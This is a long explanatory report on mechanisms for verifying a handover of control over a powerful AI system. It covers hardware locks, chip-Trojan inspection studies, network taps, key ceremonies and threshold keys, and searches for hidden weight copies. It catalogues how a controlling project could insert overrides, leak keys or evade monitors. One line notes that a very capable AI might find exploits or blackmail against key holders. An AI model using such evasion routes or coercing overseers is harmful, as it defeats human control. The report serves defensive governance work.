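The enclosure might contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Tampering would then make the chips wipe their secret keys, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Some designs would also destroy the accelerator, for example with a burst of excess voltage. A simpler enclosure only shows that someone has opened it. That may deter a project that wants to cheat in secret, but it won't deter one that has openly decided to keep power. A handover therefore needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator, even though a false alarm could ruin expensive equipment.

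Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they can't say how much it would cost per device.

### Where an override could enter

| Stage | What the project could do | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a circuit that approves any program carrying a secret mark | Outside engineers review the design files |
| Manufacture | Alter the design on its way to the factory, or bribe someone who works there | Inspectors compare finished chips with the design |
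| Firmware | Install a version that skips a rule, or disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature | Independent builders reproduce the firmware, and the chip repeats each signature check |
| Test ports | Change the chip's memory through the connections that factories use for testing | Inspectors confirm that the maker has permanently disabled them |
| Replacement parts | Install an altered chip during a repair | Inspectors pick the spare at random and watch the repair |

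Reviewing the design is similar to reviewing software, because engineers describe the chip in a programming language. Design tools then turn the description into a layout of standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each perform one logical operation. Reviewers have to read the description and also confirm that the layout matches it, because a corrupted design tool could add a backdoor, as Thompson's compiler did. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and open source. This is more realistic than publishing a whole accelerator's design, which contains valuable trade secrets.

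Even if a chip's design is flawless, someone can insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip, before or during manufacture. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest over layouts for a 7-nanometer manufacturing process. Four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, tried to leave no opening for a Trojan, while three experts tried to insert one. Even the highly optimized layouts had some exploitable weaknesses, so inspectors have to examine finished chips as well as the design.

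### Comparing chips with their design

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors can find small changes in real chips. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which the industry names by a size in nanometers (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer features.

The researchers could not add Trojans to chips that a factory had already made. Instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, one of them altered the design files afterwards, so that the files no longer matched the chips. For each chip, he made ten changes at random positions, four involving an added cell and six a replaced one. The other team then had to find the differences:

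1. They ground and etched away the silicon on the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. They took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope and joined them together.
3. They lined up the combined image with the design file and cut out each cell.
4. Software looked for cells where the design had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

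| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Image quality was part of the problem, since a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers suggested a clean room and better microscopes.

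Later work showed that better images would not be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. Their method found all the replaced cells, including the three the earlier team had missed. It also reduced false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91, but on the 65 nm chip false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as connections.

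They also found cells that do different things but look the same. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer leaves the signal unchanged. In the 28 nm generation, some inverters and buffers have their connections in identical positions. The researchers designed a small processor and showed in simulation that swapping two inverters for buffers made it treat every program as having the highest level of permission. A similar swap in a lock chip might make it approve any software.

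Designers can remedy this before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types that have an indistinguishable partner, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A malicious factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the design would no longer contain a look-alike for it to replace.

Both studies assume that the original design contains no backdoor, so a microscope comparison would not detect one that the project put in the design files. Dorschel and colleagues also leave out attacks that change the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the layout. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but using it on an entire chip would be difficult and expensive.

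### How many chips to inspect

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and have to install chips they have not examined. They should choose the sample themselves, after the project has delivered all the chips.

Suppose the project has altered 1% of a very large delivery. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 300 are all clean is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The size of the delivery hardly matters. If 20 of 2,000 chips are altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%.

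Inspectors can check fewer chips if the project has to alter more of them. If the project must alter 100 of the 2,000 lock chips to run the main system, a random sample of about 60 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

But if a single altered chip is enough, a sample of 300 has only a 15% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to examine 1,900 of the 2,000 chips, which would leave 100 chips for 2,000 accelerators. To have 2,000 left, the parties would have to order 40,000 and destroy 38,000. At 36 hours per chip, one microscope would take about 156 years to examine them.

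Imaging even the smaller sample of 300 chips would keep ten microscopes busy for 45 days at 36 hours per chip, and the chips in the 2023 study were only about one to two square millimeters in area. At 360 false alarms per chip, people would also have to recheck 108,000 cells.

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize only 70%, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 88%, and they need to examine about 430 to get back to 95%. This calculation treats the misses as independent. If every altered chip contains the same undetectable swap, inspectors could examine the whole delivery and find nothing.

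The most advanced chips are even harder to inspect. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, point out that these chips have tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. There is no known way to image one without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong in dozens of them would not guarantee that the next one is sound.

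### Making a single altered chip harmless

Since inspectors can't reliably find one altered chip among thousands, no single chip should be able to defeat the lock. In the hypothetical data center, one altered lock chip unlocks only one accelerator, which is too little to run the main system. But if that accelerator receives all of the main system's decrypted weights, it could leak them, and the project could run a copy elsewhere. Each accelerator should therefore receive only the part of the weights it needs, and its neighbors' locks should reject requests for the rest.

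Petrie and Aarne suggest another safeguard, in which three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and decide by majority vote. If one processor were altered, the other two would outvote it. Requiring all three to agree would be stricter, but it would let one altered processor shut down the accelerator. The small circuit that counts the votes also needs careful inspection, since it could be built to ignore them.

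The project might try to get two altered processors into the same lock. Inspectors can make this difficult by drawing lots to assign processors to locks. Suppose the project has altered 100 of the 2,000 processors from each of the three makers. It could control at least 100 locks if it chose where those processors went, but only about 15 on average after a random draw, which is too few to run the main system. This protection fails if all three makers use the same faulty component or the same corrupted design.

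### Seals and repairs

Even if inspectors find no tampering in a sample of chips, the project could swap in altered ones later. Inspectors should therefore keep custody of the remaining chips, watch workers install them, and then seal each enclosure.

A seal is useful only if it is hard to copy. One option is to derive a secret key from tiny, random variations in the enclosure's wiring. Drilling through the wiring changes these variations and destroys the key, which the lock needs to sign valid statements. The method needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Ordinary seals are quicker to deploy, but attackers could reportedly break some of those used in the Cold War, according to Petrie and Aarne. They still expect that tampering with a large share of a data center's accelerators would be hard to hide, especially from cameras. This is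 another reason to make sure the project would have to alter many locks.

Repairs give the project an excuse to open enclosures. The parties can reduce the number of repairs by putting extra accelerators in each enclosure and leaving failed ones in place. Larger enclosures make this easier, but someone who breaks into one gains access to more accelerators.

### Simple processors from arms control

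Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when they needed to confirm that an object was a warhead. They had to measure its radiation, but the measurements could reveal secrets about its design. Engineers therefore built devices that analyze the measurements internally and show only whether the object passes. Both sides have to trust the device, because it could leak the measurements to the inspectors or let the host country pass off a fake.

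*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes two of these devices. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation measurement. According to Cankaya, researchers have not managed in three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips.

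An old or simple chip has larger features and fewer layers, so inspectors can image it more reliably. Such a chip would be far too slow to run an enforcement model, but it could run the short decision tree of 30 yes-or-no boxes that the parties might use instead. It could then control a switch on the line that carries commands to the main system.

Heavy sampling is also practical if the mechanism needs only one such chip. The parties could order 200, install one at random, and examine the other 199. If the project had altered two or more, at least one would be among those examined. If it had altered exactly one, there would be a 0.5% chance that the parties installed it. This check works only if the design itself contains no backdoor and the inspectors can recognize an altered chip.

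Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The parties could also configure it after delivery, so the factory would not know which part of the chip to sabotage.

### Letting each side use its own chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that rival states both trust. In the MIRI design, each side uses processors that it trusts, and the two sides compare the results:

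1. Network taps inside the data center copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of accelerators.
2. The taps hash this traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The project recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps are not sending out anything else.
3. The project keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the project has to supply the matching data to a sealed room in the same facility.
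5. At least three separate computer systems in that room repeat the original computation. The project trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
6. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, the parties investigate.

Both sides need to trust only simple, non-digital parts that they can inspect. For example, a fiber splitter copies a light signal through fused glass fibers and has no electronics to corrupt.

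Repeating the work of a large AI model still requires fast accelerators that may contain backdoors. A small trusted processor gives them the inputs but withholds the result that the project reported, so a corrupted accelerator can't just copy it. The trusted processor itself then compares the accelerators' output with the reported result.

Cankaya designed the system to check whether states follow rules on AI training and use, so using it for a handover would require some changes. Random checks are good at exposing frequent violations, but 300 of them would almost certainly miss one unauthorized command among a million. Verifiers should therefore check every command for the enforcement model's approval and rerun the whole computation behind the verdict that the council has taken office.

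Hidden channels are also more dangerous in a handover. The project might send signals past the taps by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such traffic below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate it. That limit could prevent large-scale secret use of the accelerators, but a 100-character override command is only about 800 bits and could get through in about a second.

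The taps also record violations without stopping them. The parties would still need a lock, or licenses short enough that the main system would soon shut down after an alarm.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. One missing piece is a tap-side device, with its logic fixed in an FPGA, that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The parties would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A verifier's computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer to block a verdict, and each wrong answer would leak one bit of information about the project's secrets.

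### Verifying the building together

Harack and colleagues start with the whole data center. Inspectors compare the building with its plans, identify the equipment, trace the cables, and then monitor the entrances and the staff. After an intensive first inspection, they return when the project wants to replace equipment, when the verifier demands a visit, and at random times. Sensors measure power use, heat and sound. If each sensor signs its readings with its own key, the project has to forge several consistent records to hide a violation.

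The report proposes two data centers that both sides have verified in this way. The project would do its work in one, on its own territory, and both sides would check the records in the other, on neutral ground. The report also says each side could install an independently designed device on the network connections. Both devices would hash the same traffic, but only the project's would keep a readable copy. A third device, from a neutral country, could alert everyone if the hashes differed.

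This plan relies more on remote attestation than the MIRI design does, and therefore on signing keys that the project might have extracted. Inspectors who control the building from the start can reduce that risk. The project could also evade traffic monitoring by hiding information in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like ordinary rounding error. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully meets their goal, but they think existing hardware could come close.

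| Approach | Cost | Readiness | What verifiers still have to trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock built into new accelerators | Goal of adding 1–2% to data center costs, or up to 20% with strong political support | 1–4 years to add to leading designs, plus time to replace older chips | The design, the factory and the enclosure | Petrie and Aarne |
| Lock added to existing accelerators | $10 million to $100 million to develop | 2–4 years if it fits existing systems easily | The same, and that nobody can separate the lock from the accelerator | Petrie and Aarne |
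| Simple processor | Mostly the cost of inspection | Arms-control devices exist, but they do a much simpler job | The design, the inspection and whoever supplies the evidence | Cankaya |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Goal of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Goal of deployment within months, but important parts are unfinished | Their own chips, the guards and the absence of hidden channels | Cankaya |
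| Jointly verified data centers | Major investment | A few years of serious work | The inspectors, the signing keys and the monitoring of the building | Harack and colleagues |

Cost is unlikely to decide the choice, because even $100 million is trivial compared with the value of keeping control. Time matters more, because a built-in lock requires the chipmaker's cooperation years before the accelerators arrive. If the parties have only a few months, they may have to combine guards, whatever network taps are ready, and a simple processor that can cut the command line. They could also order better locks, but the project might no longer need their cooperation by the time those locks were ready.

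## Running a key ceremony that leaves no spare key

In the hypothetical data center, a five-of-nine key protects both models' weights, and other keys approve new software. A copied key opens even a well-built lock as easily as the original does. Since a key is only a number, someone could copy it without breaking a seal or altering a circuit, and inspectors would have nothing to find afterwards. The parties therefore need a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed event for creating or using an important key, that never gives anyone a chance to copy it.

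### Splitting a secret

The standard way to split a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The example below splits the secret number 7 among three holders so that any two can recover it. Every result is a remainder after division by 11, so 12 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 7.

1. The person who splits the secret, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 5. The line is 7 + 5*x*.
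2. Anna gets the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 12 and becomes 1. Boris gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 17 and becomes 6. Chen gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 22 and becomes 0.
3. To recover the secret, Anna and Boris compare their shares. The line rises by 5 between them, so one step back from Anna's share is 1 − 5 = −4, which becomes 7.

Anna learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her share fits all 11 possible secrets equally well, each with a different slope, such as a secret of 7 with a slope of 5 or a secret of 3 with a slope of 9. For a five-of-nine key, the dealer uses much larger numbers and a curve that takes five points to determine.

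However, the dealer knows the secret before splitting it and could keep a copy. The shares would be the same either way, so the nine holders could not detect the copy, even if they were all honest and their shares were genuine. A dishonest dealer could also hand out shares that don't lie on one curve. Some groups of five would then recover the wrong key, and might not find out until they needed it.

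### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder picks a secret number and splits it among all the holders. The key is the sum of those numbers, but nobody ever adds them up. With the same three people and the same arithmetic:

| Who deals | Secret number | Slope | Share for Anna | Share for Boris | Share for Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
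| Boris | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chen | 6 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Each holder adds up the shares they received and gets 1, 6 or 0, as in the first example. The key is again 7, but this time nobody has calculated it. Anna knows only her own row and column.

The holders check one another as they go:

1. Before starting, each holder confirms the list of participants and brings a device that the project did not supply. Independent builders have reproduced the software, and the holders compare its hash.
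2. Each holder publishes a disguised version of the secret number and slope. Here, that is 2 raised to the power of each, keeping the remainder after division by 23. Anna publishes 8 for her 3, and 16 for her 4. Anyone could reverse numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it at real sizes with ordinary computers.
3. Each holder tests the shares that arrive. Anna sent Chen a 4, and 2 to the 4th power is 16. From Anna's published numbers, Chen calculates 8 × 16³ = 32,768, which also leaves 16 after division by 23. The share therefore lies on Anna's line.
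4. If a share fails, the recipient complains publicly and the sender has to reveal it. The others exclude a sender whose revealed share still doesn't fit.
5. Everyone multiplies the disguised secret numbers, 8 × 6 × 18 = 864, and gets a remainder of 13. This is the public key, and all the holders should have the same one.

In step 2, the holders should first exchange commitments to what they will publish, so that nobody can steer the result.

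Holders can also use the key without assembling it. Each holder applies their share to the encrypted file and sends a partial result, and five partial results are enough to decrypt the file. This is safer than sending the shares to a server, as in the attestation procedure described earlier, because a compromised server could combine them and keep the whole key.

Encrypting the weights can still create a spare key. Software normally encrypts a large file with a fresh file key, then encrypts that file key under the holders' public key. Whoever runs the software could save the file key and later decrypt the weights without any holder's help. Many file formats also allow several recipients, so the software might encrypt the file key a second time, under a key that the project controls. Outsiders need to supervise this step on a machine they have checked. They should confirm that the file has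 only one recipient and that its public key is the one the holders calculated. These checks don't protect against an unencrypted copy that the project saved earlier.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect the translations against forgery, and a chain of them leads up to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA service. IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, at two secure sites in Virginia and California, where it uses the root key to sign the keys for everyday use in the following quarter.

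Seven outside volunteers called crypto officers serve each site. Another seven people hold recovery shares for emergencies. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 21, who come from 17 countries, and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, the IANA operator or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a signing ceremony works roughly like this:

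1. The administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. One staff member knows the combination of the safe that contains the signing device, and another knows that of the safe with the officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may have both jobs.
2. Each box opens only with the officer's key and the administrator's key together. Inside is a smart card in a sealed, numbered bag.
3. Three of the seven officers' cards switch on the device. The PIN for every card is 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the PIN adds no secrecy.
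4. Staff load the request to sign. To confirm that nobody has swapped it, a representative of the organization that sent it can read its hash aloud over a loudspeaker phone.
5. The device signs, and staff switch it off.

The officers also act as witnesses. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes checking seals, bags and serial numbers. Staff follow a script, and participants countersign each action. For the ceremony on November 12, 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the planned script, the script as annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the signing software and device. It also provides the signing computer's operating system and its hash. According to *COEN*, the operating system's public code repository, other people can rebuild the system from source and compare the result.

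A handover could copy most of this, and the transport rule is especially useful. If couriers lose track of a package containing a new key, IANA must treat the key as compromised and must not use it, even without evidence that anyone opened the package.

### The 2026 key change

IANA replaced the root key in October 2026, for only the second time since 2010. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, staff generated the new key, KSK-2024, on April 26, 2024, published it in the DNS in January 2025 so that computers around the world could add it to the keys they trust, and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption.

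Another key, KSK-2023, never went into use. According to an IANA notice reposted in *dns security and key ceremonies*, IANA generated the key in April 2023, shortly after the maker of its signing devices announced that it would discontinue them. The following year, IANA brought in successor devices and generated KSK-2024. If a handover mechanism has to last ten years, its devices could also be discontinued, and every change of device is another opportunity to copy a key.

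The old key, KSK-2017, no longer signs, but software still trusts it. Any secret copy could therefore still be useful until IANA revokes the key, which it plans to do on January 11, 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of IANA's own copies for April 29 and the creation of the next key for the day after. Revocation makes a spare signing key useless against anyone whose software has processed it, so the parties to a handover should be able to replace the keys that approve updates. Revocation doesn't work for a key that decrypts weights, because someone with the old key and an old encrypted file can always open that file.

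### What the witnesses have to take on trust

Unlike the key in the three-person example, the whole root key exists inside each signing device. The three-of-seven rule controls who can switch the device on. IANA also makes two encrypted backups for each site, and the key that decrypts them is split among seven recovery holders, five of whom must cooperate to use it. Officers don't handle the root key, and ICANN staff operate the equipment.

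| What observers can confirm | What they take on trust |
|---|---|
| The device has the expected serial number and an unbroken seal | Its chips contain no backdoor |
| The software on the signing computer has the published hash | The device's own internal software is honest |
| The device displays a fingerprint of the new public key | It chose the private key at random |
| Staff make the listed backups on camera | The device did not record the key anywhere else |
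| Staff destroy an old device | Nobody copied its contents earlier |

The devices have to meet US government security standards, but certified hardware can still generate weak keys. In 2017 researchers discovered that certified chips from the German company Infineon had for years produced private keys that an attacker could calculate from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The flaw was apparently an accident, but a dishonest maker could deliberately build in one that only it could exploit. Moti Yung and Adam Young, who studied such attacks in the 1990s, called them kleptography.

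The signatures themselves are safer because the root key uses a method with only one valid signature for each input, so the device can't hide parts of the key in its choice of signature. The parties to a handover can avoid methods that add a fresh random number to each signature, since a rigged device could use that number to leak the key. They can also have each holder generate a share on a device from a different maker, so that no single maker's flaw reveals five shares.

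IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) gives staff another way around the officers when the officers are unavailable and the existing signatures are about to expire. If officers can't send their keys in time, staff may drill open the deposit boxes while being filmed. If staff can't enter either site, they may create a temporary root key somewhere else. Drilling works because the cards stay in the building and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. These emergency powers make sense for the DNS, where an expired signature could disrupt much of the internet, but in a handover the project could drill the boxes too, so the nine holders should take their shares home.

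Staff can also collect signatures in advance. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA held one ceremony to sign keys for three quarters, when a ceremony usually covers only one quarter. In a handover, a stored signature that approved a future update would be an override, because the project could use it after the signers had changed their minds. Approvals should therefore expire quickly.

Both DNS sites are in the United States. The officer who wrote APNIC's account worries that government action could prevent officers from reaching them, and suggests considering locations such as Geneva or Singapore. If the US government ran the controlling project, it could keep every foreign witness out of both buildings. Handover ceremonies would need at least one site where the project couldn't block access.

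### When one honest participant is enough

Some ceremonies create a secret that nobody should ever use. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom, uses zero-knowledge proofs that depend on public numbers calculated from a secret one. Anyone who knew the secret number could counterfeit coins undetected. Six people generated the public numbers together in 2016, and a larger group did so for a later version. In 2023, Ethereum held a similar ceremony for a system that checks large batches of data, which drew more than 141,000 contributions.

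A small example uses powers of 2 again, with remainders after division by 23:

1. The first participant secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8, publishes the 8 and destroys the 3.
2. The second picks 5, calculates 8⁵, publishes the remainder, 16, and destroys the 5.
3. The third picks 7, calculates 16⁷, publishes the remainder, 18, and destroys the 7.

The final secret is the product 3 × 5 × 7. With numbers as large as those used in practice, someone who knew the 3 and the 7 but not the 5 could not work out the product. Each participant also publishes a proof that they updated the previous result correctly, so anyone can check the whole chain. If at least one of Ethereum's contributors picked a random number and destroyed it, nobody can recover the secret, whatever the others did. A person who trusts nobody else could take part and rely on their own honesty.

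That guarantee does not carry over to a five-of-nine key, because its holders have to keep their shares. One honest holder can't stop five dishonest ones from using the key, so at least five of the nine have to refuse to help the project. In the Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies, extra participants can only make the secret safer, but adding key holders without raising the threshold gives the project more people to bribe. The parties could still use an Ethereum-style ceremony to generate numbers whose secret nobody needs again, such as the setup numbers for a proof system that checks the project's calculations.

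Nobody can prove afterwards that they deleted a secret, because ordinary digital data can always have been copied first. One of the Zcash participants, Peter Todd, destroyed parts of his computer with a torch. A video of this can show that the computer burned, but not that nobody had already copied the secret. The same limit applies to the certificate in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) for the destruction of two old signing devices. The parties should therefore prefer a method in which the whole key never exists, because then there is nothing to delete. Where a secret has to exist briefly, like the file key for the weights, inspectors need to control the machine from before the secret is created until after it is destroyed.

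Flawed mathematics can also undermine a ceremony, even if every participant behaves well. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, found that its original proof method produced extra numbers that would let anyone counterfeit coins. Those numbers were in the public transcript of the 2016 ceremony, so destroying the secrets did not remove the risk. The company took the transcript offline, quietly repaired the system that October and announced the flaw in February 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A handover ceremony should use a method that cryptographers have studied for years, and should publish only what the method requires.

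### Constants that nobody can explain

A project that can predict the random numbers used to generate keys may not need a copy of any key. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government standardized in 2006, contained two fixed constants, P and Q, and nobody explained how they were chosen. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that someone who knew a hidden relationship between P and Q could use a little of the generator's output to predict everything that followed.

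The same kind of arithmetic shows how. Suppose Q is 2 and P is 9. The generator keeps a secret state, currently 4:

1. It outputs Q⁴ = 16.
2. It calculates its next state as P⁴ = 6,561, which leaves 6 after division by 23.
3. The designer knows that P is Q⁵, since 32 leaves 9. Raising the public output 16 to the 5th power also leaves 6, so the designer has the generator's next secret state.

Everyone else sees only 2, 9 and 16. If the numbers were full-sized, they could not work out the 5, even with the complete source code. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the US National Security Agency had designed the generator with such a backdoor, and the US standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014.

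The network equipment company Juniper used this generator in its firewalls, with a different Q that it also did not explain. Other code was supposed to scramble the output and make the weakness harmless, but a bug skipped that step. In 2012 someone broke into the company's code and replaced Q. Whoever knew the matching secret could then decrypt private connections through the affected firewalls. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. The intruder took over an existing weakness by changing one constant, so someone else might also take over a hidden override that a project built for itself.

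Auditors should treat an unexplained constant in a handover mechanism as they would an unexplained line of code. Designers often explain their constants by deriving them from something familiar, such as the digits of pi. This leaves more freedom than it seems to, because a designer could try pi, then the square root of 2, then different ways of rounding each, until one produced a weak constant.

Public randomness avoids this if the parties first publish the exact formula that will turn a random number into the constant, and only then obtain a number that nobody could have known in advance. They could generate it together, as they would a training seed, or take it from a public service such as drand, whose operators produce random numbers jointly under a threshold key. The random numbers behind secret keys have to stay private, however, so holders need their own sources. They can mix several,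 such as a device's generator and a hundred throws of a die, so that one bad source doesn't make the result predictable.

### How many holders should it take?

A higher threshold makes it harder for the project to collect enough shares, but easier for missing or hostile holders to block the key. Suppose each of nine holders has an independent 20% chance of being secretly controlled by the project. The project then controls at least five shares about 2% of the time, and at least three about 26% of the time. With a threshold of five, the project also needs five holders to block the key, since four refusals would leave five shares. The last column below instead assumes that all holders are honest but each has a 10% chance of losing a share or being unreachable.

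| Shares needed | Project can use the key alone | Project can block the key | Honest holders can't use the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 26% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 87% | 61% |

Five of nine is a sensible compromise if the two kinds of sabotage are equally harmful, but they may not be. If the main system is already running, blocking the key does little until someone has to restart the system, whereas a project that can decrypt the weights on its own may escape the mechanism permanently. The parties might then prefer six of nine, which lowers the project's chance of using the key alone to 0.3% and raises its chance of blocking the key to 9%. They can also set different thresholds for different jobs, such as a high one for decrypting the weights and a low one for stopping the system.

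These figures assume that the holders are independent. Suppose instead that three governments each appoint three holders, and the project has a 20% chance of controlling each government along with its appointees. Controlling two governments would give the project six shares, enough to use the key, so its chance of using the key rises to about 10%. If one body appoints all nine holders, the chance is 20%, ten times as high as for independent holders, even though each holder is individually as trustworthy as before.

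Holders can also lose their independence later. They may live under the same laws, keep their key shares at the same bank or use the same model of phone. A project with very capable AI might find a security flaw, or something to blackmail each holder with, before their governments noticed. The DNS officers come from many countries, but they all went through one selection process. For a handover, different parties should appoint the holders, including parties that distrust one another, and no two holders should use the same equipment. Publishing the holders' names would let outsiders look for connections between them, but the project would also learn whom to approach.

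### Lost shares and replacement holders

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held an online election whose result nobody could decrypt. Members voted from October 17 to November 16. Decryption required the shares of all three trustees, and Moti Yung, the kleptography researcher, had lost his. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's statement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

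The three-of-three rule prevented any two trustees from secretly reading individual votes. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a share, a three-of-three key fails about 14% of the time and a two-of-three key only 0.7%. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), the association decided to switch to two of three, and Yung resigned as trustee. IACR (2025) scheduled a second vote from November 21 to December 20.

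An election can be held again if key shares are lost, but a successor council that couldn't decrypt the main system might have nothing to take over. A holder who works for the project could also pretend to have lost a share, and nobody could prove otherwise. Regular checks reduce both risks. IANA's recovery holders have to prove once a year that they still have their shares. Handover holders could do this by helping to decrypt a harmless test file, which would also show that the shares still work.

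When a share is lost, the remaining holders can issue a new one without assembling the key. They should also refresh all the shares, in case someone else obtains the missing one. In the three-person example, the holders could jointly generate a random line that passes through zero, such as 3*x*, and add its values to their shares. The shares 1, 6 and 0 become 4, 1 and 9, and the secret is still 7. An old share no longer works with the new ones. If a project stole one share a year, yearly refreshing would stop it from collecting five that match, provided enough holders delete their old shares.

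The power to replace holders needs as much protection as the key. If the project could declare holders missing and choose their replacements, it could fill five seats without stealing any shares. The party that appointed a missing holder should therefore choose the replacement, and the other parties should have time to object before the new holder receives a share.

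## Looking for second copies and ways around the lock

The key holders, lock chips and inspectors in the hypothetical data center all protect one building. If the project kept a copy of the main system's weights elsewhere, it could hand the building over to the council and start the copy the next day. It could do the same with a more capable successor that it had trained in an undeclared data center. Every check described so far could still pass, because the system the council received would be genuine, even though the project no longer needed it.

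### Why absence is hard to prove

A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but Harack and colleagues point out that showing it lacks one is much harder. The same is true of copies. Inspectors can prove that the project cheated by finding a second copy, but a search that finds nothing shows only that there was no copy in that building at the time.

Inspectors usually start by checking the specific claims in declarations, then look for anything missing. If verifiers know how many advanced chips exist, each chip they account for leaves fewer for secret use, though secret chip production would make the count wrong. Weights can be copied without limit, so verifiers have to look mainly for what someone would need to use a copy, such as chips, electricity and staff.

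Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish hidden uses of known computing clusters from hidden clusters. A cheater will choose whichever is less likely to be discovered, so better sensors in known buildings achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that monitoring selected data centers reveals nothing about ordinary unmonitored ones or secret facilities.

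### Accounting for chips and computing time

Inspectors could account for chips by matching the makers' sales records against the serial numbers in declared buildings and asking to see any chips reported as broken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips worldwide. Under its draft treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

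The count would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a second copy. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 100 accelerators can run the main system, the project needs less than 0.01% of one year's output. It could buy them through a front company, report working ones as broken, or rent them from an ordinary cloud provider. Even under the 16-chip limit, it could spread them over seven buildings, although slow connections between the buildings would limit the system's performance.

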